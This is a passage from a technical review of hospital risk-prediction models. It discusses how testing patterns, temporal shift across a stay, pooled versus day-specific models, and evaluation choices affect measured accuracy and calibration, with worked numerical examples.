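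Record-keeping also affects the second version at the start of a stay. Its scores are so unstable in the first hour without a complete blood count that Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At three Boston-area hospitals, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. However, 72.4% of sepsis cases occurred in the first 12 hours, so the early alerts partly reflect real risk.

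### Do measurement patterns carry over to other hospitals?

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated what a patient's values predict from what the pattern of testing predicts. He predicted death in hospital for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, using nested sets of inputs. The snapshot set consisted mainly of the latest values, the trajectory set added summaries of trends, variability and severity, and the pattern set added the frequency and timing of the measurements, for a total of 510 inputs.

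Pike trained the main models on 7,762 patients from MetaVision, one of the two charting systems in MIMIC-III. He tested them unchanged on 21,682 later patients of the same hospital from MIMIC-IV, and on 43,878 patients in 204 hospitals from eICU, a public American intensive care database. His main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. In the eICU test set, where 12.3% of patients died, predicting a 12.3% risk for every patient would score about 0.373, and the trajectory model scored 0.294.

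Trajectories raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 at the original hospital and from 0.790 to 0.819 in eICU, and lowered log loss by about 0.014 in both. Observation patterns helped only at the original hospital, where they raised the AUROC further to 0.876 and lowered log loss by 0.0056. In eICU, log loss rose by 0.0011, with a confidence interval that included zero. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, the patterns worsened prediction by 0.0034, with an interval that excluded zero.

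The patterns did carry over in the opposite direction. Models trained on eICU gained 0.0040 from them in eICU hospitals left out of training, 0.0054 in MetaVision and 0.0038 in MIMIC-IV. The gain in the two Boston cohorts remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to the size of the MetaVision one. Adding MIMIC-IV patients to the Boston training data brought no clear gain in eICU. He suggests that variety in measurement practice matters more than the number of patients. The results are consistent with this, although the databases also differ in their patients and in how they define variables.

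Pike then removed measurements, which roughly imitates a later, more sparsely recorded part of a stay. When he kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, spreading them over the 48 hours gave a lower log loss than keeping a random quarter, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.043 for the pattern model. Removing the final 12 hours also affected the pattern model most. Its log loss was 0.032 higher than when the same number of measurements were removed at random, compared with 0.007 higher for the trajectory model.

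He also tried two ways to recover the lost performance, using models trained and tested within eICU. Recalibration refits only the slope and intercept of the predictions. Retraining refits the whole model on records with the same proportion of measurements missing. The table shows the pattern model's log loss minus the trajectory model's, so a negative number means the patterns helped.

| Test records | No repair | Recalibrated | Retrained |
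|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.0040 | | |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter kept | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| Final 12 hours missing | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | |

Retraining restored the full advantage of the patterns but worsened predictions on complete records. Retraining the pattern model on half of the measurements raised its log loss on complete records by 0.0035, nearly as much as the patterns had lowered it. Retraining on a quarter of the measurements raised it by 0.0175, more than four times as much. A hospital that retrained on sparse late-stay records and used that model for every day might therefore lose accuracy on the densely recorded early days.

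Pike simulated the removals, and staff don't skip tests at random. He also made predictions only at 48 hours after admission, so his results don't show how the value of the patterns changes from the second day to the tenth.

### Training on weekdays and testing on weekends

Jeanselme and colleagues studied a naturally occurring shift between weekday and weekend admissions to intensive care in MIMIC-III. Weekend patients had a higher death rate than weekday patients (15.2% against 12.7%). In the first 24 hours, staff measured glucose 3.3 times on average in weekday patients and 2.5 times in weekend patients, but they measured calcium slightly more often in weekend patients.

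DeepJoint is an LSTM that reads 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours, along with which tests are missing and the time since the last set of tests. It uses one internal state to predict when the next measurement will happen, which tests it will include and how long the patient will survive. Training on all three is meant to stop the network from relying too heavily on the testing habits of one setting. In theory, predicting several outcomes makes a network more robust, but the argument holds only for very small changes in the input.

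The team trained each model twice, once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, and tested both versions on the same weekend patients. The C-index is the probability that, of two patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the one who dies sooner.

| Model | Trained on weekdays | Trained on weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Last result of each test | 0.666 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, values only | 0.674 | 0.687 |
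| Last results and test counts | 0.687 | 0.703 |
| LSTM with missingness and timing | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 |

The models with information on testing did better at weekends even after training on weekdays, which goes against the common advice to drop such information so that a model will transfer. But the standard deviations are about 0.02, so most of the gaps could be noise. The evidence for DeepJoint is firmer in the reverse test, which trained on weekend patients and tested on the larger weekday group. DeepJoint scored 0.726, against 0.708 for the LSTM with the same inputs and 0.700 for the LSTM with values only, with standard deviations of about 0.006. A weekend in the same hospital is also a mild change compared with a move to another hospital, and the study covers only the first day of the stay.

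### Keep these signals or drop them?

The argument for dropping features that reflect care or record-keeping is clearest for early warnings. If a model raises a patient's score because a doctor has ordered a blood culture, the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Dropping orders also made little difference in Michigan, where the simple model without them scored 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 for the Epic model. For other outcomes, the main worry is that these features don't transfer. Pike cites two other studies from 2026. In one, such features made sepsis mortality models transfer less well, and in the other, they added little to trajectories for predicting kidney injury.

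However, deleting the counts and times of tests doesn't remove the staff's choices from the data. The remaining values still come from the patients whom staff chose to test, and missing values still have to be filled in. Jeanselme and colleagues found that models without information on testing were less accurate, and usually no more stable, when the setting changed. The case for deleting this information is also weaker when a hospital trains a model on its own records and uses it on its own patients. The fall in testing from the first day to the tenth recurs in every patient's stay, so the training data already contain it. A model can learn what a missing test means on each day if its parameters can depend on the day. It would still need checking after any change in testing practice, including when an alert leads staff to order more tests.

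It therefore seems reasonable to keep signals from care and record-keeping when predicting death within one hospital, but to leave out orders that reveal the diagnosis when the aim is to warn clinicians before they suspect it. With or without those orders, an evaluation of the warning should count only scores produced before the first relevant order.

Pike also combined the predictions of the trajectory and pattern models, using 10,909 eICU patients to set the weights. The weight on the pattern model was 0.498 for complete records, 0.257 with half of the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter. The combination's log loss was lower than the recalibrated pattern model's by 0.003, 0.006 and 0.009, respectively. A hospital could similarly reduce the weight on testing patterns as records become sparser during a stay, although Pike did not test this beyond the first 48 hours.

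## Why can one fixed model do worse later in the stay?

Analysts often train a single model on data from every day of the stay, without accounting for which day each record comes from. This pooled model learns an average of the daily relationships between predictors and outcome, weighted by the number of patient-days in each period. Most patients leave early, so the late days contribute few patient-days. If the relationship changes during the stay, the pooled model will stay close to the early relationship and may differ greatly from the late one.

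### How the average is weighted

Let πₜ be the share of the training rows that come from period t. With enough data and a flexible enough form, a pooled model learns the following risk for predictor values x:

P(Y | x) = Σₜ wₜ(x) × P(Y | x, t), where wₜ(x) = πₜ P(x | t) / Σₛ πₛ P(x | s)

The weight wₜ(x) is the share of rows with predictor values x that come from period t. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (2022) derives the same formula for combining several sources of images.

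The weights depend on x, so the model predicts better for some late patients than for others. Suppose 10% of rows are late, and that half of the late patients but only 1% of the early ones have a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for long-term ventilation. Then 85% of the rows with a tracheostomy are late, and a flexible pooled model mostly learns the late relation for those patients. The model's predictions are worst for late patients who look like early ones. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) proves a related result, that combining separately trained models with the same weights for every input can perform badly even in very simple problems.

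How analysts sample rows also changes the average. Wiens and colleagues trained their *C. difficile* models on at most three random days from each patient, because some patients would otherwise have counted up to ten times as much as others. This protects against overfitting to a few long stays but lowers the weight of late days. A patient with three eligible days contributes all three, while each day of a 30-day stay has only a 10% chance of entering the training set.

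Survival models also average over time. Cox regression, the most common model for the time until an event, gives each predictor one constant hazard ratio, the factor by which the predictor multiplies the event rate. If the true ratio changes, the estimate is a time-weighted average of the changing ratios on the log scale, as *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains. The average also depends on when patients leave follow-up, so two studies of the same disease could report different ratios only because one followed its patients for longer. The observed ratio can change over time even when the causal effect is constant, because patients differ in unmeasured ways and the most susceptible tend to have the event first.

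### A worked example

Suppose acute severity (A) and frailty (F) are independent yes-or-no predictors, each present in half of the patients. The training data contain 900 early patient-days, on which the risk of the outcome is 20% with A and 4% without it, regardless of F, and 100 late patient-days, on which the risk is 20% with F and 4% without it, regardless of A. Since A and F are equally common in both periods, the pooled risk for every patient is 0.9 times the early risk plus 0.1 times the late risk. For a frail patient without acute severity, this is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, although the patient's late risk is 20%.

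| Patient | True risk, early | True risk, late | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute severity and frailty | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acute severity only | 20% | 4% | 18.4% |
| Frailty only | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The pooled model's risk estimates are almost right for all patients early in the stay but badly wrong for half of them late in the stay. Late in the stay, the model estimates a 5.6% risk for a frail patient without acute severity, whose true risk is 20%, and an 18.4% risk for an acutely ill patient without frailty, whose true risk is 4%.

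Among 100 late patient-days, 25 in each group, the expected numbers of cases are 5, 1, 5 and 1 in the order of the table, and the numbers of non-cases are 20, 24, 20 and 24. This gives 12 × 88 = 1,056 pairs of a case and a non-case. Counting ties as half, the pooled model ranks the case higher in 628 pairs, so its late AUROC is 0.59. A model fitted to the late relation would rank by frailty alone and place the case higher in 728 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.69.

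| Patient-days | AUROC, pooled model | AUROC, correct model for each period |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A loss of 0.10 in the late period shrinks to 0.01 overall because late days are only a tenth of the data. This small overall loss hides a larger effect on a warning system. If the system alerts staff at a predicted risk of 10%, the pooled model flags the 50 late patients with acute severity and finds 6 of the 12 late cases, the same number that flagging half of the late patients at random would find on average. The late-specific model also flags 50 patients but finds 10 of the 12 cases.

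The outcome rate and the pooled model's average prediction are 12% in both periods, so neither reveals the problem. Detecting it requires comparing predictions with outcomes among the late patients. Those with predicted risks of 18.4% or 20% have the outcome 12% of the time, and so do those with predicted risks of 4% or 5.6%.

In this deliberately extreme example, one predictor loses all its influence and the other, which started with none, becomes influential. Real shifts are probably milder, so the loss from pooling would be smaller.

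### Three causes of failure

A single model can miss a change in the relation between its inputs and the outcome if it has no time input, if it has one but its form doesn't let time change the weights on the other inputs, or if it has too few cases from late in the stay to learn from.

Whether a conditional shift exists depends on which variables the model has as inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. If the inputs leave out education, people with the same inputs have different chances of employment in the two states. In the worked example, the omitted variable is the period, and the risk for given values of A and F changes between periods. Adding the period as an input turns this conditional shift into a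 covariate shift, because the risk for given inputs then stays the same. Time usually stands in for something else, such as a week of ventilation or of antibiotics, and if the inputs captured that fully, the day of stay might add nothing.

**No interactions with time.** Let L be 1 on late days and 0 on early ones. A logistic regression with A, F and L as separate terms gives L a weight of exactly zero in the worked example, because the outcome rate is the same in both periods. Its predictions for the four groups are 20.4%, 18.0%, 5.2% and 4.4% in both periods, so it ranks patients just as the pooled model does. The correct model needs terms that multiply L by the other predictors:

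log-odds = −3.18 + 1.79 × A + L × (1.79 × F − 1.79 × A)

With these terms, it remains a single model but its effective weights change during the stay, so it is no longer fixed.

Wiens and colleagues describe their baseline as ignoring the time index, but its inputs included the day of admission, encoded as five yes-or-no variables. It had no interactions between the day and the other predictors, so comparing it with their time-varying model tests whether the weights need to change, rather than whether the day is useful. Decision trees and neural networks can find interactions without an analyst specifying them, so a time input may be enough for these models if the data are plentiful.

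Analysts who do specify interactions have to choose which ones. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction*, predicted bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that lead into a large vein. They tested whether the effect of each of their 21 predictors changed with time since the start of the catheter episode, and only the effect of being in intensive care changed significantly. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) used the same single interaction in a later model. With 970 infections, the tests could easily have missed moderate changes in the effects of the other predictors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a single model for all days is more vulnerable to errors in its assumed form, and that relaxing their assumptions might take much more data.

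A model may have the right form and still fail to learn the late relation because there are too few late cases. In the worked example, the 100 late patient-days contain about 12 cases, 10 of them frail. The standard error of the late weight for frailty is about 0.80, three times the 0.27 for the early weight of acute severity. Both weights have a true value of 1.79, but a 95% confidence interval for the late one would run from about 0.2 to 3.4, or an odds ratio between 1.2 and 29. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, would shrink such an uncertain interaction towards zero and leave the model close to the pooled one.

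Oh and colleagues argue that an LSTM could in theory learn a changing relation even though it uses the same parameters at every step. Their experiments with controlled shift support this when the training set is large enough. If they are right, a fixed network does worse on late days mainly because it has too little training data.

### Why a separate model for each day can fail too

Fitting a separate model to each day removes the averaging, but each model then learns from far fewer patients. This is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains however many patients are in the sample, such as the pooled model's error from mixing two relations. Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be sampled.

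In the worked example, suppose an analyst estimates the late risk of frail patients without acute severity as the observed rate in the training data. The pooled estimate uses 250 patient-days and has a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points, but it has a bias of 14.4 points. An estimate from the 25 late patient-days has no bias and a standard error of 8 points, so it is usually better. For patients with neither predictor, the pooled estimate has no bias and a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the late-only estimate, so pooling is better.

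If the true late risk of the frail group is 10% instead of 20%, the pooled estimate becomes 4.6%. Its typical error, combining bias and variance, is about 5.6 points, compared with 6 points for the late-only estimate. Pooling is therefore slightly more accurate here, even though the group's risk has more than doubled since the early period. A real conditional shift justifies separate models only if it is large relative to the noise in the late data.

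Splitting the late period further makes the noise worse. If the 100 late patient-days cover ten days equally, each day has ten patients and an average of 1.2 cases. About 28% of such days would have no cases, and a regression fit to one of those days can't estimate any weights.

Fitting a separate model for each day can also work poorly late in the stay. Gao and colleagues predicted the risk of infection within seven days for 30,862 catheter episodes at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, updating the prediction daily until day 30. Only 872 episodes (2.8%) were still at risk after day 30. One approach was to fit a separate Fine-Gray model, a survival regression that allows for competing events, at each of the 31 landmarks (prediction days). From day 10, these models had lower AUROCs than all the other dynamic models, including a single Fine-Gray model fitted to the stacked data of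 all days. From day 14, the fitting procedure sometimes failed to converge. The separate models' calibration slopes were below 1 on every day, a sign of overfitting. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shrinking sample and to the fact that separate models can't use data from neighbouring days.

The *C. difficile* study by Wiens and colleagues had 905 predictors and 258 infected patients in its training set, split across six periods. Separate models for each period had an AUROC of 0.80 on the test year, compared with 0.81 for the pooled model. Among patients at risk for more than 15 days, however, the separate models seemed slightly better even than models fitted jointly, which share information across periods. We would expect this if the relation between predictors and infection changes most late in the stay, but there were few infections among those patients, and the difference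 could be chance. In Hug and Szolovits's data, one model for all days did as well as day-specific ones, but the data stopped after the first week.

The best compromise depends on how fast the relation changes. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study a sequence of observations whose distribution changes by at most Δ at each step. If a model learns from the latest r observations, its error is at most roughly

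√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures the flexibility of the model. The first term is the sampling error, which falls as r grows, and the second is the error from using out-of-date observations, which rises. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). If the relation changes eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long and the error bound is half as large.

Nobody knows Δ in advance, so Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with a small window and keeps doubling it until the estimates from the shorter and longer windows differ by more than sampling error would explain. Their theory assumes independent observations, but successive days of one patient's stay are strongly related. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how many neighbouring days a model should share information across.

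The same trade-off arises when hospitals pool their data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) shows with American intensive care records that adding patients from other hospitals can improve or reduce accuracy at the original one. A larger training set reduces noise, but each added source shifts the training data towards its own distribution in proportion to its share of the rows. Early days affect a model of late days in the same way, because they add many rows from a different distribution.

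Sharing some parameters and separating others can reduce both kinds of error. Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018), in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, compared three approaches to predicting death in hospital for groups of intensive care patients in MIMIC-III: one model for everyone, a separate model for each group, and a network with a shared LSTM layer but separate final weights for each group. The third did better than the other two, both within the groups and overall. The groups were types of patient, so the result supports partial sharing in general but doesn't show how much it would help across the days of a stay.

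### When a fixed model loses nothing

A fixed model needs no correction if only the distribution of the predictors changes, the form of the model is right and the data are plentiful. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove this for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They show that no method using the same labelled data can beat maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such models, by more than a constant factor, even when the model is used on a different mix of patients. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.

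The remaining error is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training rows. I_S measures how much information the training patients provide about each parameter, and I_T measures how much each parameter matters for the target patients. Suppose a model estimates one risk for each of two groups, and the first group makes up 90% of early patients but 10% of late ones. If the model is trained only on early patients, the trace is 0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.1 for late patients and 2 for early ones. The error is therefore about 4.6 times as large on late patients, though it still shrinks towards zero as n grows. A pooled model that also trains on late rows would do better on late patients.

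The guarantee fails if the model's form is wrong. Suppose the log-odds of death rise steeply with age only after 70, but the model uses a straight line. If most early patients are under 70, the line will fit them well but be too flat for the older patients who remain later. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarises the classic result that giving more weight to training rows that resemble the target patients helps when the form is wrong and is unnecessary when it is right. Ge and colleagues suggest that very flexible modern models come close to having the right form. This is plausible for large datasets, but less so for a hospital with a few hundred infections.

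A fixed model's AUROC may fall during the stay even when its risk estimates remain correct, as in the earlier example with three risk groups. If the mix of patients changes but the risk for given predictors does not, a well-calibrated model remains calibrated while its AUROC rises or falls. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this is the usual pattern for prognosis, where the predictors describe causes of a future outcome. In 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular disease models, van Amsterdam found that AUROC did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, although only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

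### Why a change in the outcome rate harms calibration first

Diagnosis usually runs the other way, since a disease causes the symptoms that predict it. As in the earlier example of a symptom that signals a higher risk when prevalence rises, the predictors keep the same distribution among cases and among non-cases. The AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so it doesn't change. Calibration does, because the correct log-odds rise by the same amount for every patient:

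new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(new odds of disease / old odds of disease)

One of van Amsterdam's simulations uses a single measurement that averages 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUROC is 0.76 at any prevalence. A value of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so a model fitted where prevalence is 20% gives a patient with that value a risk of 20%. Where prevalence is 50%, the correct risk is 50%. The model would still rank patients in the right order, but an alert with a fixed threshold would miss many more patients than its designers intended.

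In this case, the ranking of patients on the same day of their stay is unaffected, but a ward contains patients on different days at the same time. Suppose the 20% prevalence applies early in the stay and the 50% prevalence applies late, with equal numbers of patients in each period. A model without a time input still has an AUROC of 0.76 across all patients. Adding the period as an input raises it to 0.81 because the model can then rank a late patient above an early one with the same measurement. No interactions are necessary because the correction is the same for every patient in a period.

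## How is a model's accuracy over the stay measured?

A model that updates its prediction every day produces twelve scores for a patient who stays twelve days, but the patient has only one outcome. To report an AUROC, an analyst has to decide which scores to count and what outcome to compare each one with. The usual options are to evaluate the model at a fixed time before the event, use each patient's highest score, count every score, or evaluate each day of the stay separately.

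The choice of which scores to count can change the measured accuracy. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a neural network that estimates every hour whether an intensive care patient will develop sepsis within six hours. The researchers trained it on MIMIC-IV and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC there was 0.67 when they counted every hourly score and 0.61 when they counted only the score six hours before onset.

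### Counting back from the event

To measure how well a model predicts an infection two days ahead, an analyst uses each infected patient's score from two days before the positive test. Patients who never become infected have no such day, so the analyst has to assign them an index day, often the day of discharge. Wiens and colleagues objected that this compares patients who are about to test positive with patients who are about to go home. The two groups look quite different in the record, so telling them apart is easy and has little clinical value. Clinicians also can't know in advance that a patient is two days away from an infection.

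The Berlin group tested how much measured accuracy depends on the index time invented for patients without sepsis. They first used the end of each patient's record. Then they paired each patient with a random septic patient whose sepsis began no later than the first patient's record ended, and used that onset time instead. This put both groups at similar points after admission. On MIMIC-IV, the change lowered the AUROC of the score six hours before the index time by 0.14. On the Berlin data it made almost no difference, so the size of the bias is hard to guess without testing.

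Counting back from onset can also affect what a model learns. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) used 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital to train and test five algorithms in several ways. One used a single sample from 12 hours before sepsis onset, or from a random time for patients without sepsis, and another used samples from every six hours of the stay. The best AUROC was 0.906 with the single samples and 0.756 with the repeated ones. The gap depended heavily on the algorithm. One method based on decision trees fell from 0.906 to 0.566, while another fell only from 0.777 to 0.756.

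The best AUPRC fell from 0.466 to 0.007, but much of that drop occurred because positive samples became rarer, going from one for every 15 negative samples to one for every 750. A model with no predictive ability would score about 0.06 at the first ratio and 0.001 at the second. The models trained on single samples had also learned to associate high blood oxygen with sepsis, which Lauritsen and colleagues considered wrong and probably a result of the sampling.

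### The highest score of the stay

A ward usually sets a threshold and acts the first time a patient's score crosses it. To approximate this, Wiens and colleagues take each patient's highest daily score up to the day before the positive test or discharge, and calculate the AUROC from these scores.

However, a longer stay gives the model's score more chances to cross the threshold. If a model wrongly flags a patient on 5% of days, independently from day to day, about 10% of two-day patients and 40% of ten-day patients will have at least one false alarm. The same matching of onset times shortens the records of patients without sepsis, and it raised the AUROC of the highest scores by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin.

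Judging a model by each patient's highest score also hides when during the stay it fails. A patient infected on day 12 counts as a success if the score peaked on day 2 for an unrelated reason, even if the model missed every later sign. Wiens and colleagues partly address this by reporting how far in advance the model identified each case. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) collects stricter measures. Event recall is the share of events with at least one alarm in a set period beforehand, alarm precision is the share of alarms that fall within that period before an event, and distance to event measures how early the alarm came. With a two-day period, an alarm on day 2 would not count towards an infection on day 12.

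### Counting every score

If the analyst counts every score, patients with long stays supply most of the rows. Do and colleagues prefer this method because it resembles continuous monitoring, and they weight the rows to correct for differences in record length. If every patient counts equally, each day of a 30-day stay has a thirtieth of the weight of a one-day stay, so a failure late in the stay is even harder to see in the overall result.

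The analyst also has to choose the outcome for each row. Wiens and colleagues labeled every day of a stay with the stay's final result, so 258 infected admissions in their training year produced 2,608 positive days, about ten each. With this labeling, the model has to predict an event ten days away on the first day but only one day away on the tenth, so accuracy can rise during the stay simply because the event is getting closer.

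A label such as "dies within the next 24 hours" keeps the task the same every day but makes positive rows rarer. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) predicted death in intensive care every four hours. In its MIMIC-IV data, patients died in hospital in 9.6% of stays, but died within 24 hours after only 2.2% of prediction times.

An AUROC over all rows also gives little idea of the number of alarms. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, the network tested in Berlin raised 0.25 alarms an hour (about six a day) for each MIMIC-IV patient without sepsis, and 0.55 an hour (about 13 a day) for each such patient in Berlin. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut these numbers to about 1.4 and 3.4 a day. These counts are still hypothetical. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*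 (2020) points out that nobody responded to alarms calculated afterwards from old records. If clinicians had acted on the first alarm, the patient's later data, and so the later alarms, would have been different.

Counting rows also makes the results look more certain than they are, because successive days of one patient are similar. In survey statistics, n rows in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rows. If 100 patients stay ten days each and ρ is 0.8, the 1,000 rows are equivalent to about 122 independent rows, and a confidence interval that ignores this is almost three times too narrow. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole patients, with all their days. All of a patient's stays should also be on the same side of the training/test split.

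### Scoring each day separately

Scoring the model separately for each day or period shows a drop in accuracy late in the stay that the overall AUROC hides, as in the worked example with acute severity and frailty. But the mix of patients also changes from day to day, which can lower the AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct.

In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction*, Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an intensive care record a model needs. They compared several models on eight tasks, covering death, length of stay and diagnoses, in two adult datasets and one paediatric dataset. Each model received the first 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours of a stay. In the main experiment, they kept only stays of at least 48 hours, so the patients were the same for every window. Every model's average AUROC fell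 by 0.055 to 0.077 when the window shrank from 48 hours to 6.

They then repeated the experiment with every stay long enough for each window, since a hospital would make a prediction at hour 6 for everyone still in the unit. The shorter windows included many more patients, and the length-of-stay task gained a third category for stays under two days. Accuracy no longer changed steadily with window length, and Krähenmann and colleagues warn that readers should compare models only within a window. The ranking of the models was much the same, but TabPFN 3.5, a general-purpose model for tables of data, came closer to the leading model than before.

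The first version isolates the value of more hours of data, but it includes only patients who are still there at hour 48, and nobody knows at hour 6 who those patients will be. The training data suggest that about half of the MIMIC-IV stays were shorter than 48 hours. The second version estimates how well the model would work at hour 6 in practice, but it can't show whether the model improves from hour 6 to hour 48.

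*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) also uses the same patients at every hour. At each of the first 12 hours in intensive care, it predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, including only patients who were still alive and in hospital at 24 hours. Its bootstrap draws 2,000 samples of patients and uses the same samples for every hour and every comparison score, so differences between hours or models don't come from sampling different patients. The results don't cover patients who died in the first day, when an early warning might matter most.

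Excluding short stays is common, and it causes the same difficulty whenever the rule depends on something that happens after the prediction. Wiens and colleagues left out 24,389 of 73,454 admissions because the patient went home or tested positive before the end of the third day. They did so reasonably, since infections that early probably began before admission. But the model also makes predictions for days one and two, and its accuracy on those days is known only for patients who stayed at least three days. Lauritsen and colleagues, who excluded stays under 24 hours or over 50 days, acknowledge that a hospital could not apply such a rule to new patients. One solution is to begin predictions on day three, when the hospital knows who is still there. Upper limits are a bigger problem for studying temporal shift. The Berlin study cut every record at seven days, so it can't show what happens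 in the second week.

The best way around the cohort problem is to compare two models on the same patients on the same day. If the fixed model's AUROC falls from day 2 to day 10, the change in patients may be the cause. But if a model with time-varying weights does better than the fixed model on the day-10 patients, the change in patients can't explain the difference between the models. Small samples make this difference hard to detect. With 12 cases among 100 late patient-days, as in the worked example, an AUROC of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is nearly as large as the 0.10 loss the comparison is meant to detect.

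### Why accuracy seems to rise and then level off

Some recent studies report that accuracy rises early in the stay and then remains high, which would suggest that temporal shift does little harm. *DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) uses MIMIC-IV to test a neural network that predicts death from the first 4 to 96 hours of the record.

| Hours of record | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
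| 4 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The AUROC levels off after 12 hours, while the AUPRC rises for another day or so. This is compatible with a model that works equally well for the first four days, but it isn't strong evidence of one. Guo does not give the number of patients behind each row. The median intensive care stay in MIMIC-IV was only 1.7 days in the data that Do and colleagues used, so most patients had left long before 96 hours. If the 96-hour row leaves them out, it describes a much smaller and sicker group. If it includes them, the model's input covers the final hours of most stays, when the outcome is often obvious.

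The network's inputs also include diagnosis codes for the current hospital stay. Hospitals may assign these after discharge, so Wiens and colleagues used only codes from earlier admissions. The codes probably don't explain the high accuracy, because blanking them out at test time left the AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. Blanking out procedures, such as ventilation, lowered the AUPRC by 0.19. With the patients, inputs and 72-hour window of earlier studies, the network had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.54, so the height of the curve depends heavily on the test setup.

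*Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* reports an even steeper rise. In MIMIC-IV, its AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.936 over the whole stay, but it started lower and reached 0.989 by discharge from intensive care. The AUPRC was 0.413 overall and 0.921 at discharge. If the discharge figures come from each patient's last prediction, they measure how well the model separates patients who are about to die from patients who are about to leave, which is again the easy comparison. The study also filled gaps between measurements by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line from one value to the next. Unless the analyst repeats this step for each prediction time using only data available by then, the filled-in values contain information from the future.

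### Calibration by day

Calibration can differ between models that rank patients about equally well. *ICare-DT* (2026) tested several models on 7,016 intensive care stays of at least 48 hours, which included 1,006 hospital deaths. One model based on decision trees had an AUROC of 0.881 and a calibration slope of 1.13, while a combination of several models had an AUROC of 0.885 and a calibration slope of 0.995.

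The calibration slope across all days can be near 1 even when the model is poorly calibrated late in the stay. In the worked example, the pooled model predicts exactly the average risks in the pooled data, so its overall slope is 1. The slope is about 1.1 on early days but only about 0.14 on late days, which means that most of the differences in predicted risk between late patients don't correspond to differences in outcome. The calibration intercept wouldn't show this, because the average prediction matches the outcome rate in both periods. Both the slope and the intercept are therefore needed for each period. Single days usually have too few events for a reliable slope, so it makes sense to group them, for example into days 1 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 14, and 15 onward.

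### Stability

A model may be accurate on every day and still be hard to use if its scores jump around. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measured this by adding measurements to the end of a patient's record, or removing them, and recalculating the score with the same trained model. Their stability score is the average of

|f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

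over pairs of times no more than ten minutes apart, where f(t) is the predicted risk at time t. Lower is better. They also counted flips, the number of times the score crosses the alert threshold in either direction.

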